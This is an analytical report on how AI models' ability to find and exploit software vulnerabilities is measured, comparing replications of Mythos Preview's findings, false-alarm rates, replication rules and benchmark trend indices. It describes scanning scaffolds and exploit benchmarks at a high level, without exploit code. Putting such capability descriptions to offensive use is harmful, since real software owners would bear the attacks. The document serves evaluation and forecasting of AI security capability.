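Anthropic designed and ran both tests, but outsiders built the benchmark that gave similar results in May. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), models attempted to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, each with the same scaffold and 300-turn limit. Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing in the target for 21 of the flaws. No other model did so for any flaw, except one that succeeded on two inside a proprietary scaffold. Anthropic ran the Claude models, and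 the benchmark's creators verified the results. Later in 2026, Anthropic reported that a wide gap remained between Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on both this benchmark and the Firefox test.

These are strong results about building exploits, at least compared with Anthropic's earlier models (GPT-5.5 came much closer on some tests). Anthropic claimed less about finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and that the public frontier models of the time were "extremely competent" at finding them, though they thought Mythos Preview found more flaws, and more severe ones. Showing that an older model can find a flaw does not refute the claim that Mythos Preview was far better at exploiting one.

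### AISLE's test with the code picked out in advance

Within hours of the announcement, the security company AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, published the most widely discussed replication. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, showed small or cheap models the function containing each flaw (a named block of a program, often a few dozen lines) and asked whether it had security problems. Each model received a single message and had no tools.

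Fort's messages also contained hints. For FreeBSD, Fort explained that the function handled data from the network and that the sender controlled a particular length, which makes the flaw dangerous. For OpenBSD, Fort told the model to consider what happens when the numbers the code compares become so large that they wrap around, which is the behavior the flaw depends on.

All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. One of them, GPT-OSS-20b, is an open-weight model that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments). The OpenBSD flaw was much harder to find. GPT-OSS-120b recovered it completely and Kimi K2 partly, while Qwen3 32B, which had analysed the FreeBSD flaw well, described the OpenBSD code as robust.

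Fort told the models which defences were missing in FreeBSD and asked how an attacker might proceed, but he didn't have them build an exploit. Most gave sensible outlines. He then told them about the practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome. None of them found the same solution, though some suggested others, which nobody tested. Fort said explicitly that the experiments did not show that open models could find and weaponise the flaw by themselves.

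They did show that many models can recognise a flaw of the FreeBSD kind once someone has located the function and knows what to ask. That is useful to know, especially for a model as small as GPT-OSS-20b, where it would have been harder to predict. But *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System* (Becker and Martin, 2026), the security company Theori's paper on its own scanner, describes this as the easiest step. Someone still has to find the right function among thousands of files and separate real flaws from harmless oddities.

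### The same question about repaired code

A model that reports a flaw in everything would also have scored eight out of eight. After a reader noticed that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort gave six of the models both versions, three times each, and added the results to his article on 9 April.

| Model | Reported a flaw in the vulnerable version | Reported a flaw in the repaired version |
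|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All six | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The last three models answered "vulnerable" every time, so their verdicts did not distinguish the vulnerable version from the repaired one. They were not simply guessing, because they described the real problem in the vulnerable version, mostly with the right arithmetic. But on the repaired version, most of the models made up technically wrong reasons why the repair could fail. A maintainer who received both reports would have to check the code to know which to believe.

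### Whole files instead of single functions

In *Needles and haystacks* (17 April 2026), another security company, Semgrep, reported what happened without such narrowing. Semgrep gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw and then, separately, only the function, with eight runs in each condition. The prompt was essentially "find the vulnerability in this file", which still gives a smaller hint by telling the model that there is one.

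When given the whole OpenBSD file, no model fully explained the flaw in any of the 40 runs, and Opus 4.6 named the wrong function every time. When given only the function, Opus 4.6 explained the whole flaw in one of eight runs and two of its three components in the other seven. It usually missed the wraparound, which AISLE had pointed out in its prompt. So the hint probably explains part of GPT-OSS-120b's success, although seven other models had the same hint and did not recover the whole flaw.

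The FreeBSD results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 named the right function and gave a partial explanation in two of eight whole-file runs. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven, but only after presenting a different, incorrect finding. When they received only the function, both models gave a partial explanation in all eight runs. They described a way around a length check, but the vulnerable function has no such check. Semgrep doesn't state which version of the code it used, and this explanation would fit the repaired version better. If the models were looking at repaired code, they could not have given the answer that Semgrep scored as fully correct.

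A third company, Vidoc Security, had much more success with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, each model found the FreeBSD flaw in three of three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of its runs on that code, while GPT-5.4 never did. Vidoc gave the model the right file, had it plan how to split the file into chunks (42 for FreeBSD), and then started a separate agent on each chunk. The agents could consult the rest of the code, but Vidoc didn't tell them which chunk contained the flaw.

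Opus 4.6 therefore succeeded in none of eight runs on the whole OpenBSD file, but in all three runs when it worked through the file in chunks. The two companies used different prompts and scoring, so splitting the file may not account for all of the improvement, but it is the most obvious difference. Both models came close to the flaws in FFmpeg and in wolfSSL, an encryption library, but did not identify them. Vidoc Security did not attempt an exploit or report the number of false findings in the other chunks.

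The most controlled of these experiments came from University College London. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the right file for each of six flaws that Mythos Preview had found or probably found. The models had tools for reading the code but no hints and no internet access. Each had three attempts per flaw, and a person judged whether its answer matched the known flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts and Kimi K2 in none. Kimi K2 had found the FreeBSD flaw every time in AISLE's isolated function, but missed it three times out of three here. (The versions may differ.)

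The third model succeeded once in 18 attempts. David and Gervais call it Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier in their methods is that of Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. If the identifier is right, they tested a model that was almost a year old when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The result would then be a useful baseline for an older model, but not evidence about Opus 4.7.

The three models submitted 53 candidate flaws in 54 attempts, including in most of the attempts that failed. Most of the candidates that didn't match the target flaw looked plausible, and some may have been real. Because every file contained a known flaw, David and Gervais could not measure how often the models would report a flaw in sound code, and they recommend that future tests include sound code.

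### How false alarms add up

Most code in a real search is sound, so false alarms can outnumber real findings even when the false alarm rate is low. For example, if a program has 10,000 functions and 10 are flawed, a model that finds every flaw but also flags 5 per cent of the sound functions will raise about 500 false alarms.

There are 9,990 sound functions, and 5 per cent of them is about 500. The model therefore raises about 510 alerts, of which 10 are right:

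10 ÷ (10 + 9,990 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02, or 2 per cent.

This model would get a perfect score on a test that used only the 10 flawed functions. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each alert would need about 255 hours to check them all, or more than 25 hours for each real flaw.

Now suppose another model finds only five of the ten flaws but flags just 0.1 per cent of the sound functions. It raises about 15 alerts, and a third of them are right. If the firm has time to check 50 alerts and picks them at random, it will find about one flaw with the first model. With the second, it can check every alert and find all five flaws. The second model is more useful, despite detecting half as many flaws, because its false-alarm rate is fifty times lower.

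Small models raise many false alarms. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), three local models scanned 224 files, and a substantial proportion of their alerts concerned harmless code. A second stage, such as the automatic check for memory errors that Carlini and colleagues used, can remove many false alarms. A working exploit is even better proof that a flaw is real. Skill at building exploits therefore helps a model find flaws, because it can test its own findings. Semgrep adds that keeping only the findings with a working exploit will discard some real flaws.

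The same question applies to Mythos Preview. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that nobody can tell whether the published examples are representative without knowing the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* later reported that the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects by 22 May. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and judged 1,726 of them (90.8 per cent) real. That is far better than 2 per cent, but it doesn't give the false-alarm rate for unfiltered output. Anthropic's procedure has the model check candidates again and sends the most severe to human reviewers first, so the 1,900 were probably better than the average raw finding.

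### Scanning everything with small models

AISLE's next experiment addressed the main criticism of its first. In *System Over Model*, Fort built a simple scanner that sends every file in a project to a cheap model. The model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews each finding in several rounds. It can search the rest of the code during the review, but it can't run the program at any stage.

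Fort first tried the scanner on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair. Six models each scanned both versions three times. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in one of 18. Three of them, GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B, had also taken part in Fort's experiment with the isolated function. There they found the flaw in nine of nine runs and wrongly flagged the repaired version in four of nine. With the scanner, they found the flaw in six of nine runs and wrongly flagged the repaired version in one of nine. The extra review removed most of the false alarms, but the models also missed the flaw more often, perhaps because of the review or because they now had to read a whole file.

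Then GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort checked the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, and several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began to investigate another that was about 26 years old. Because nobody knew about these bugs in advance, the prompt could not have contained hints about them. This is good evidence that a small model in a suitable scaffold can find unknown bugs in heavily reviewed software, though their severity was not yet clear.

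Fort's results are weaker evidence that the scanner would have found what Mythos Preview found. The successful runs on the FreeBSD flaw scanned only the file that contains it. Fort argues that a full scan would give the same result, because the scanner treats each file separately. A full scan would flag the flaw, but the flaw would also have to rank high enough among hundreds of findings for someone to look at it. Fort also reports new bug candidates in OpenBSD, but doesn't claim that the scanner found the 27-year-old flaw.

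For *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw, using two open-weight models that can run on one consumer graphics card. At first, neither model reported the flaw. Gemma 4 31B hallucinated a length check that wasn't in the code. GPT-OSS-20b identified the flaw, but its review rounds gave conflicting results and the scanner dropped the finding.

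Both failures were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of that one file, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs. GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14 repeats of the review stage. False alarms were the more persistent problem. When clearbluejar checked the 30 findings from Gemma's original run against the code, only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the famous flaw. That rate, about 3 per cent, is close to the one in the invented example above.

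An extra stage, which checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to 4. The FreeBSD flaw was on neither model's list, so clearbluejar ran the new stage on it separately, and the stage kept it five times out of five. Every part of the system has therefore worked at least some of the time, but no single run started with the 50 files and produced a short list containing the flaw.

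Becker and Martin came closest to a full replication. Theori's scanner used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both public before Mythos Preview, and nobody selected which functions it examined. In OpenBSD, it covered all of the roughly 29,000 lines of networking code. It reported the FreeBSD, OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws and probably a fourth that Anthropic had found in Firecracker, a program for running virtual machines. It also found twelve flaws that Anthropic had not disclosed. However, Theori knew which parts of each project contained the famous flaws and pointed the scanner at them. For FreeBSD, the scanner only identified the cause of the flaw, while Mythos Preview also built an exploit.

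### What makes a replication fair

The FreeBSD flaw appears in every one of these experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The function, with hints | Found by 8 of 8 models |
| Vidoc Security | The file, which the model split into chunks | Found in 6 of 6 runs |
| Fort, scanner | The file, with several rounds of review | Found in 13 of 18 runs |
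| David and Gervais | The file, with tools for reading code | Found in 4 of 9 runs |
| Semgrep | The file | Fully explained in 0 of 40 runs, partly in 2 |
| clearbluejar | About 50 files | Reported in 0 of 2 full runs |

The models and scoring differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of scope. It does show that "an older model found it" means little unless the conditions are stated. Five rules would make such a claim comparable with the original.

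1. Give the older model the same starting information. Nobody who knows the answer should write hints for it.
2. Use the same scope. If the new model searched hundreds of files, the older one should too.
3. Ask for the same end product. Recognising a flaw, finding it and exploiting it are three different tasks.
4. Count false alarms, including on sound code and on the repaired version.
5. Run each model several times, and decide in advance how many.

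Three runs, the usual number here, are enough to show that a model can do something, but three failures don't show that it can't. To be 95 per cent confident that a model's chance of finding a flaw in each run is below 10 per cent, you would need 29 failures in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark from AISLE, tested ten small or cheap models on the files containing 95 real flaws that AISLE's system had discovered. The best model found 65 of them over four runs. On average, a single run found only 68 per cent of what the same model found in four, so a test with one run would have understated every model. But runs on the same flaw tended to succeed or fail together, so extra runs help less than independent runs would. Testing a wider range of flaws is therefore more useful than doing a very large number of runs on one.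 The median model found only 31 per cent of the flaws in programs written in C, the language of the most famous Mythos examples.

None of the experiments in the table included Mythos Preview, which was available only to selected companies, so its success rate on the same task is unknown. Carlini and colleagues found the OpenBSD flaw over about a thousand runs, in which each agent concentrated on a different file, but they don't report how many runs examined the right file or how many of those missed the flaw. If Mythos Preview finds it once in twenty tries, GPT-5.5's three failures in the London experiment don't show that GPT-5.5 is any worse. Anthropic's Firefox and crash tests are more convincing on this point because both models attempted the same tasks the same number of times.

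Following these rules also helps avoid underrating the newer model. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th of 17 in the share of known flaws it found, behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run. The test covered one type of flaw, in which a website lets users reach records that belong to others. But Mythos was running inside a product set up to look for many types, and Semgrep scored its answers differently from those of the other models. The result gives reason to doubt that Mythos is best at everything, but it doesn't measure how far behind Mythos is.

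### When the scaffold may do the narrowing

Fort defended his first test by arguing that a good scaffold would have isolated the relevant code anyway. Anthropic's scaffold also narrows the search. It has the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw, then assigns each agent a file to focus on, starting with the highest-rated. So it would be wrong to make an older model search an entire operating system in one prompt when Mythos Preview did not have to.

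This defence works if the scaffold selects the code without help from anyone who knows where the flaw is, processes the sound code in the same way, and puts the real flaw on a list short enough for someone to check. AISLE's first test fails the first condition because a person chose the function and wrote the hints. Vidoc Security's procedure passes within the file, since the model divided it into chunks itself, but a person chose the file. Theori's scanner passes within the part of the project it searched. AISLE's full scan of FreeBSD meets all three conditions for the new bugs it found, but not for the flaw that made Mythos Preview famous.

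An older model inside a better scaffold is a legitimate baseline only if the scaffold existed, or someone could easily have built it, at the time. Clearbluejar added the last filter after reading the false alarms it was meant to remove, so the filter still needs testing on code that played no part in its design. AISLE has a stronger claim to an earlier baseline. Fort writes that AISLE's system had been searching real software since mid-2025 and that, by April 2026, outsiders had validated more than 180 of its discoveries, including flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL that were over 25 years old. AI systems could therefore find old, overlooked flaws in important software before Mythos Preview, and Theori's results suggest they could have found most of Anthropic's published examples.

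For exploits, better scaffolds and human help have so far closed much less of the gap. Only one other model fully succeeded on the Chrome benchmark, and it needed a proprietary scaffold to exploit two flaws, while Mythos Preview exploited 21 with the standard scaffold. An independent research company used Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but Carlini and colleagues say the model needed human guidance. Mythos Preview needed very little guidance. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit the next morning.

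## Comparing the result with the measured trend

Mythos Preview built exploits that Opus 4.6 could not, although the two models came out two months apart. Whether that was more than two months of ordinary progress depends on how fast models had improved over the previous year or more.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Few benchmarks stay useful for that long. Most older models score near zero on a test hard enough for this year's models, and the new models all get nearly full marks on tests that suited the older ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets round this by linking tests through models that took more than one of them. If one model took tests A and B, and another took B and C, their results on B make it possible to compare the difficulty of A and C.

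Each AI model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is

score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 3 and slope 1, a model of ability 4 would score 73 per cent and one of ability 5 would score 88 per cent. The slope reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can do one can soon do most of the others, so the curve is steep and, as Epoch AI points out, the benchmark will probably saturate quickly.

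A computer then looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed it by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The abilities of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time, although the calculation used no dates.

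One number cannot describe everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. A model with ordinary overall ability can therefore be exceptional at security, which is a good reason to build a separate index from security benchmarks.

### From a score to months ahead

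To get a trend, Epoch AI takes every model that had the highest score when it came out and fits a straight line to those scores by release date. A new model's lead over the line, in months, is

months ahead = (model's score − trend value on its release date) ÷ trend's monthly rise.

Suppose the trend line is at 100 in January and rises 2 points a month, reaching 106 in April. A model released in April with a score of 114 is (114 − 106) ÷ 2 = 4 months ahead, because the line reaches 114 in August. If the line were at 106 in April but rose only 1 point a month, the same score would be 8 months ahead. A large lead can therefore mean that the model is unusually good or that earlier progress was slow.

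GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, scores 161.71 on Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The trend line was at 160.13 on that date and rises by about 1.18 points a month, so the model was (161.71 − 160.13) ÷ 1.18, or about 1.3 months, ahead. That is well within the usual scatter. Epoch AI expected the next record-setting model on that date to score between 157.20 and 164.78 with 90 per cent probability, which is from 2.5 months behind the line to 3.9 months ahead. GPT-5.5 Pro is one of the 13 models that determine the line, so its score raised the line slightly, and its true lead may be a little larger.

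### What the security index found

Epoch AI used the same method for its June security index. Most of the index's fifteen or so benchmarks measure how well models build exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three (1 to 5 months). Both intervals lie above zero, so each model was probably ahead of trend. The size of Mythos Preview's lead is much less certain, and could be anything from a few months to more than a year of ordinary progress.

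In July Epoch AI added GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also called a very large leap, but gave no figure in months. If GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview have similar scores, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the trend line is probably smaller, because it came out three months later, when the line was higher. The same score would put it about four months ahead instead of seven. The two models' scores are close on ExploitBench, which tests exploit building on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, quotes OpenAI's figures as 73.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.2 for Mythos Preview and 78 for Mythos 5.

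However, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for AI developers, rates the model only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 and adds that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe flaws in the evaluation. The two assessments are hard to reconcile. GPT-5.6 Sol came out two and a half months after GPT-5.5, so if it had scored the same on Epoch AI's index, its lead would have shrunk from three months to about half a month, which would not be a very large leap.

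The results may differ partly because the tests measure different things. Irregular's newest benchmark, FrontierCyber, gives a model a real product, such as a phone or a database, and a goal, such as reading a protected file, but no hint about where a flaw might be. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index ask the model to exploit flaws that someone has already found. GPT-5.6 Sol could have been a large advance at exploiting flaws and a small one at finding them. Irregular's shorter tasks couldn't have shown much difference between the two models, because both solved all 22 at least once.

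Epoch AI's figures cover models released up to July, but Irregular has since tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On CyScenarioBench, which consists of long, multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent. This is a large improvement over one predecessor, but expressing it as months ahead of the trend would require a line fitted to earlier models' scores on the same challenges.

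The models have to be compared on the same challenges because FrontierCyber changes as software makers fix their products. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10 per cent) in its first published result and 34 of 226 (15 per cent) in the later one. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 38 per cent with the earlier figure would make the success rate seem to have almost quadrupled, when it is two and a half times Sol's later figure. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* warns against comparing models tested at different times.

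Irregular also sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions look unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the easy challenges, 15 per cent of the medium ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63, 30 and 39 per cent. Both models solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, so a reader would learn little from an announcement that a model had solved a "hard" challenge. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, which Irregular calls "elite".

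### Why people disagreed about Mythos Preview in the spring

The security tests that people quoted in April and May asked for quite different things.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must do | Mythos Preview | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Puzzles from hacking competitions | Find and exploit a weakness | 100% | Best score in November 2025: 82% |
| CyberGym | The description of a known flaw | Make the program crash | 83% | Opus 4.6: 67% |
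| ExploitGym | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | Run unauthorised code | 157 of 898 | GPT-5.5: 120 |
| ExploitBench | A known flaw and its repair | Reach as many of 16 stages of control as possible | 74.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.5% |
| The Last Ones (AISI) | Access to a simulated company network | Take over the network in 32 steps | 3 of 10 attempts, later 6 of 10 | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |

Some of these tests were saturated, which hides differences between models. By the formula for the expected score, models of ability 4 and 6 would score 98.2 and 99.8 per cent on a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, and a reader would call them equal. If its difficulty were 5, the same models would score 27 and 73 per cent.

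Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that by April, the Cybench benchmark was no longer very informative about the company's best models. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the puzzles it tried in each of ten trials. A perfect score only sets a minimum for the model's ability.

CyberGym is less obviously saturated. *CyberGym* (2025) describes its 1,507 tasks as reproducing known vulnerabilities in 188 projects. Epoch AI suspects that Mythos Preview's score of 83 per cent leaves very little room for improvement. Some of the task descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and the instructions don't make clear that a crash caused by a different flaw won't count. When any crash counts, the best models succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. Anthropic later raised Opus 4.6's score from 67 to 74 per cent, which cut Mythos Preview's lead over it from 16 points to 9.

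XBOW, which makes an automated hacking system, tested six frontier models on its private web-exploit benchmark and avoided the crowding near 100 per cent by reporting odds, the success rate divided by the failure rate. A model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9, and one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time has odds of 19, so a chart of odds makes the second model look twice as good. This can mislead readers who take the bars for success rates, but odds are a reasonable measure because their natural logarithm is a × (C − D), which represents ability relative to difficulty in Ho and colleagues' formula. Epoch AI converted XBOW's odds back to success rates for its index and could not confirm any other details of the benchmark.

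The two versions of Mythos Preview shared a name, which added to the confusion. AISI tested the early version first. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this version completed The Last Ones, which would take a person about 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then did the same. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6, a difference within the margin of error. A reader could fairly conclude that OpenAI had caught up in about two weeks.

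AISI then tested the version that Anthropic had given to companies. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, a difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. But the results on Cooling Tower and ExploitGym also favor the later version, and together they make a good case that it was stronger than GPT-5.5.

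Even in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), where the gap is wide, Mythos Preview doesn't lead on every type of software. It exploited more flaws than GPT-5.5 in ordinary programs (107 to 71) and in the browser engine (38 to 27), but fewer in the core of the Linux operating system (12 to 22). Opus 4.7 exploited only 7 flaws in all, fewer than the 15 exploited by the older Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task out of the two hours allowed, while Opus 4.6 spent 67, so Opus 4.7's low score may be due more to stopping early than to lack of skill.

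The remaining confusion was between finding flaws and exploiting them. ExploitGym and ExploitBench give the model the flaw, so a high score on either doesn't show that the model could have found it. The separation is imperfect because a model may come across another flaw on the way. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview got unauthorised code to run in 226 ExploitGym tasks, but in 69 of them it didn't use the intended flaw. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 36 tasks, 21 of them without the intended flaw. Mythos Preview therefore had about six times as many successes as Opus 4.6 in total, and about ten times as many using the intended flaw. An attacker would care only about the total, but the narrower count is the better measure of skill at exploiting a given flaw.

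There was no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed. The count in May was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. The increase coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million in credits that Anthropic provided for using its models, so it doesn't show that the model found more flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily inspected program for transferring data, Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier AI tools.

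### Sudden jumps and "emergent abilities"

On some tests, models score near zero for years and then improve within months. Researchers were arguing about whether such jumps are real well before Mythos Preview. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In arithmetic, for example, models below a certain size got almost every answer wrong, and scores rose steeply above that size.

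Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness of emergent abilities came from how researchers scored the answers. If a sum counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets most digits right still scores zero. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for the same kind of answers, the improvement looked smooth.

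Tasks with many steps are all-or-nothing in the same way. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^20.

| Success rate for each step | Success rate for the 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A nine-point improvement in the success rate of each step takes the whole task from usually failing to usually succeeding. Someone who measures only whole tasks would therefore report a breakthrough, even though progress on the individual steps was steady.

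The results on AISI's test network are consistent with both views. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never took over the network. The early version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22, about 40 per cent more, and took over the network three times, which no model had done before. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, a model would finish 3 attempts in 10 with a success rate of 96.3 per cent per step, and 6 in 10 with 98.4 per cent. Real attacks are less regular, because an agent can often retry a failed step, and several attempts may get stuck at the same difficult point, as happened when the early version could not get past part of Cooling Tower.

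Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a similar pattern in the company's private tests. Success rates on easy and medium tasks rose steadily over 18 months, while those on hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then reached roughly 60 per cent by late autumn. The hard tasks require a model to combine several flaws, so steady gains on the parts could have produced the jump. But Irregular also changed its scaffolds over that period and thinks the changes contributed.

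Partial credit does not always make progress smooth. Cheng and colleagues still found steep thresholds on ExploitBench, which gives credit for each of 16 stages. Every model they tested could reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress toward controlling the program, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the engine's inner protection. Some stages may need an idea that weaker models never produce.

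A jump in whole-task success still matters under Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's argument. The owner of a network cares whether an attacker takes it over, and an attacker who completes only 31 steps hasn't done so. Their argument does offer a way to predict the jump, provided that somebody measures success on the single steps in advance and can also predict how fast it will improve. Even a fairly precise forecast for the steps can give only a vague one for the task. In the 20-step example, a success rate of 95 to 99 per cent per step means a rate of 36 to 82 per cent for the whole task.

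Later work tried to predict the jumps themselves. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the jump appear at a smaller model size. From those results, they could sometimes predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing would have the ability. That range is useful but limited, because developers increase training so quickly. The method also needs a suitable set of training examples.

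Benchmark indices are less reliable when nearly all models score close to zero. Ho and colleagues point out that the data then lie on the flat part of the S-curve, which makes the benchmark's difficulty hard to estimate. They suspect that their method makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are. If they are right, a forecast based on it would put the jump in scores too late.

### Does "not specifically trained" mean "to be expected"?

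In its April announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws, and that these skills came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. People expect a new model to improve generally, but that does not by itself show that these particular skills were to be expected.

The conclusion also requires that general improvement was on trend and that people knew how much hacking skill a given amount of it would bring. Anthropic's own evidence counts against the first premise. In its system card, Mythos Preview appears above the earlier trend on a version of Epoch AI's general index that includes hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, though the error bars are large because few of the benchmarks were hard enough.

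The premise that hacking skill keeps pace with general capability also held up poorly. On Epoch AI's general index, GPT-5.5 scored 158.67, about 1.2 months behind the trend, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06, about 1.7 months behind. Given the uncertainty in their scores, both could be exactly on trend. On the security index, however, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.6 Sol was far above it. Predicting their hacking skill from their general scores would therefore have underestimated both models.

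"Not explicitly trained" also leaves open what the model practised. A model that spends much of its training repairing faulty code learns a great deal about how code fails, whether or not anyone intended to teach it hacking. This makes the skill easier to explain afterwards, but it may make it harder to predict, because a developer who isn't aiming at a skill has less reason to measure it during training.

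The trend in security scores is a better argument that the capability was to be expected, and it doesn't depend on how Anthropic trained the model. Scores had been rising since early 2025, and at that rate they would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026. A forecaster using this trend could have expected the capability, but not as early as April.

### What a trend cannot settle

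The number of months by which a model leads the trend depends on the period used to estimate that trend. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated how fast the length of security tasks that models can complete is growing. The Decoder reported the doubling time as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Suppose a new model completes tasks four times as long as the best model could a year earlier, which is two doublings. At the rate since 2019, two doublings should take 19.6 months, so the model is 7.6 months ahead of the trend. At the rate since 2024, they should take 11.4 months, so the model is slightly behind.

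The general index gives a more extreme example. Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to the earlier models that don't. The older line rises by about 6 points a year and the newer one by 14. GPT-5.5 Pro is 1.3 months ahead of the newer line and would be about 35 months ahead of the older one if that trend had continued. The older line is not a defensible baseline for 2026. But an analyst in late 2024 had no other, and would have called the first reasoning models a dramatic break.

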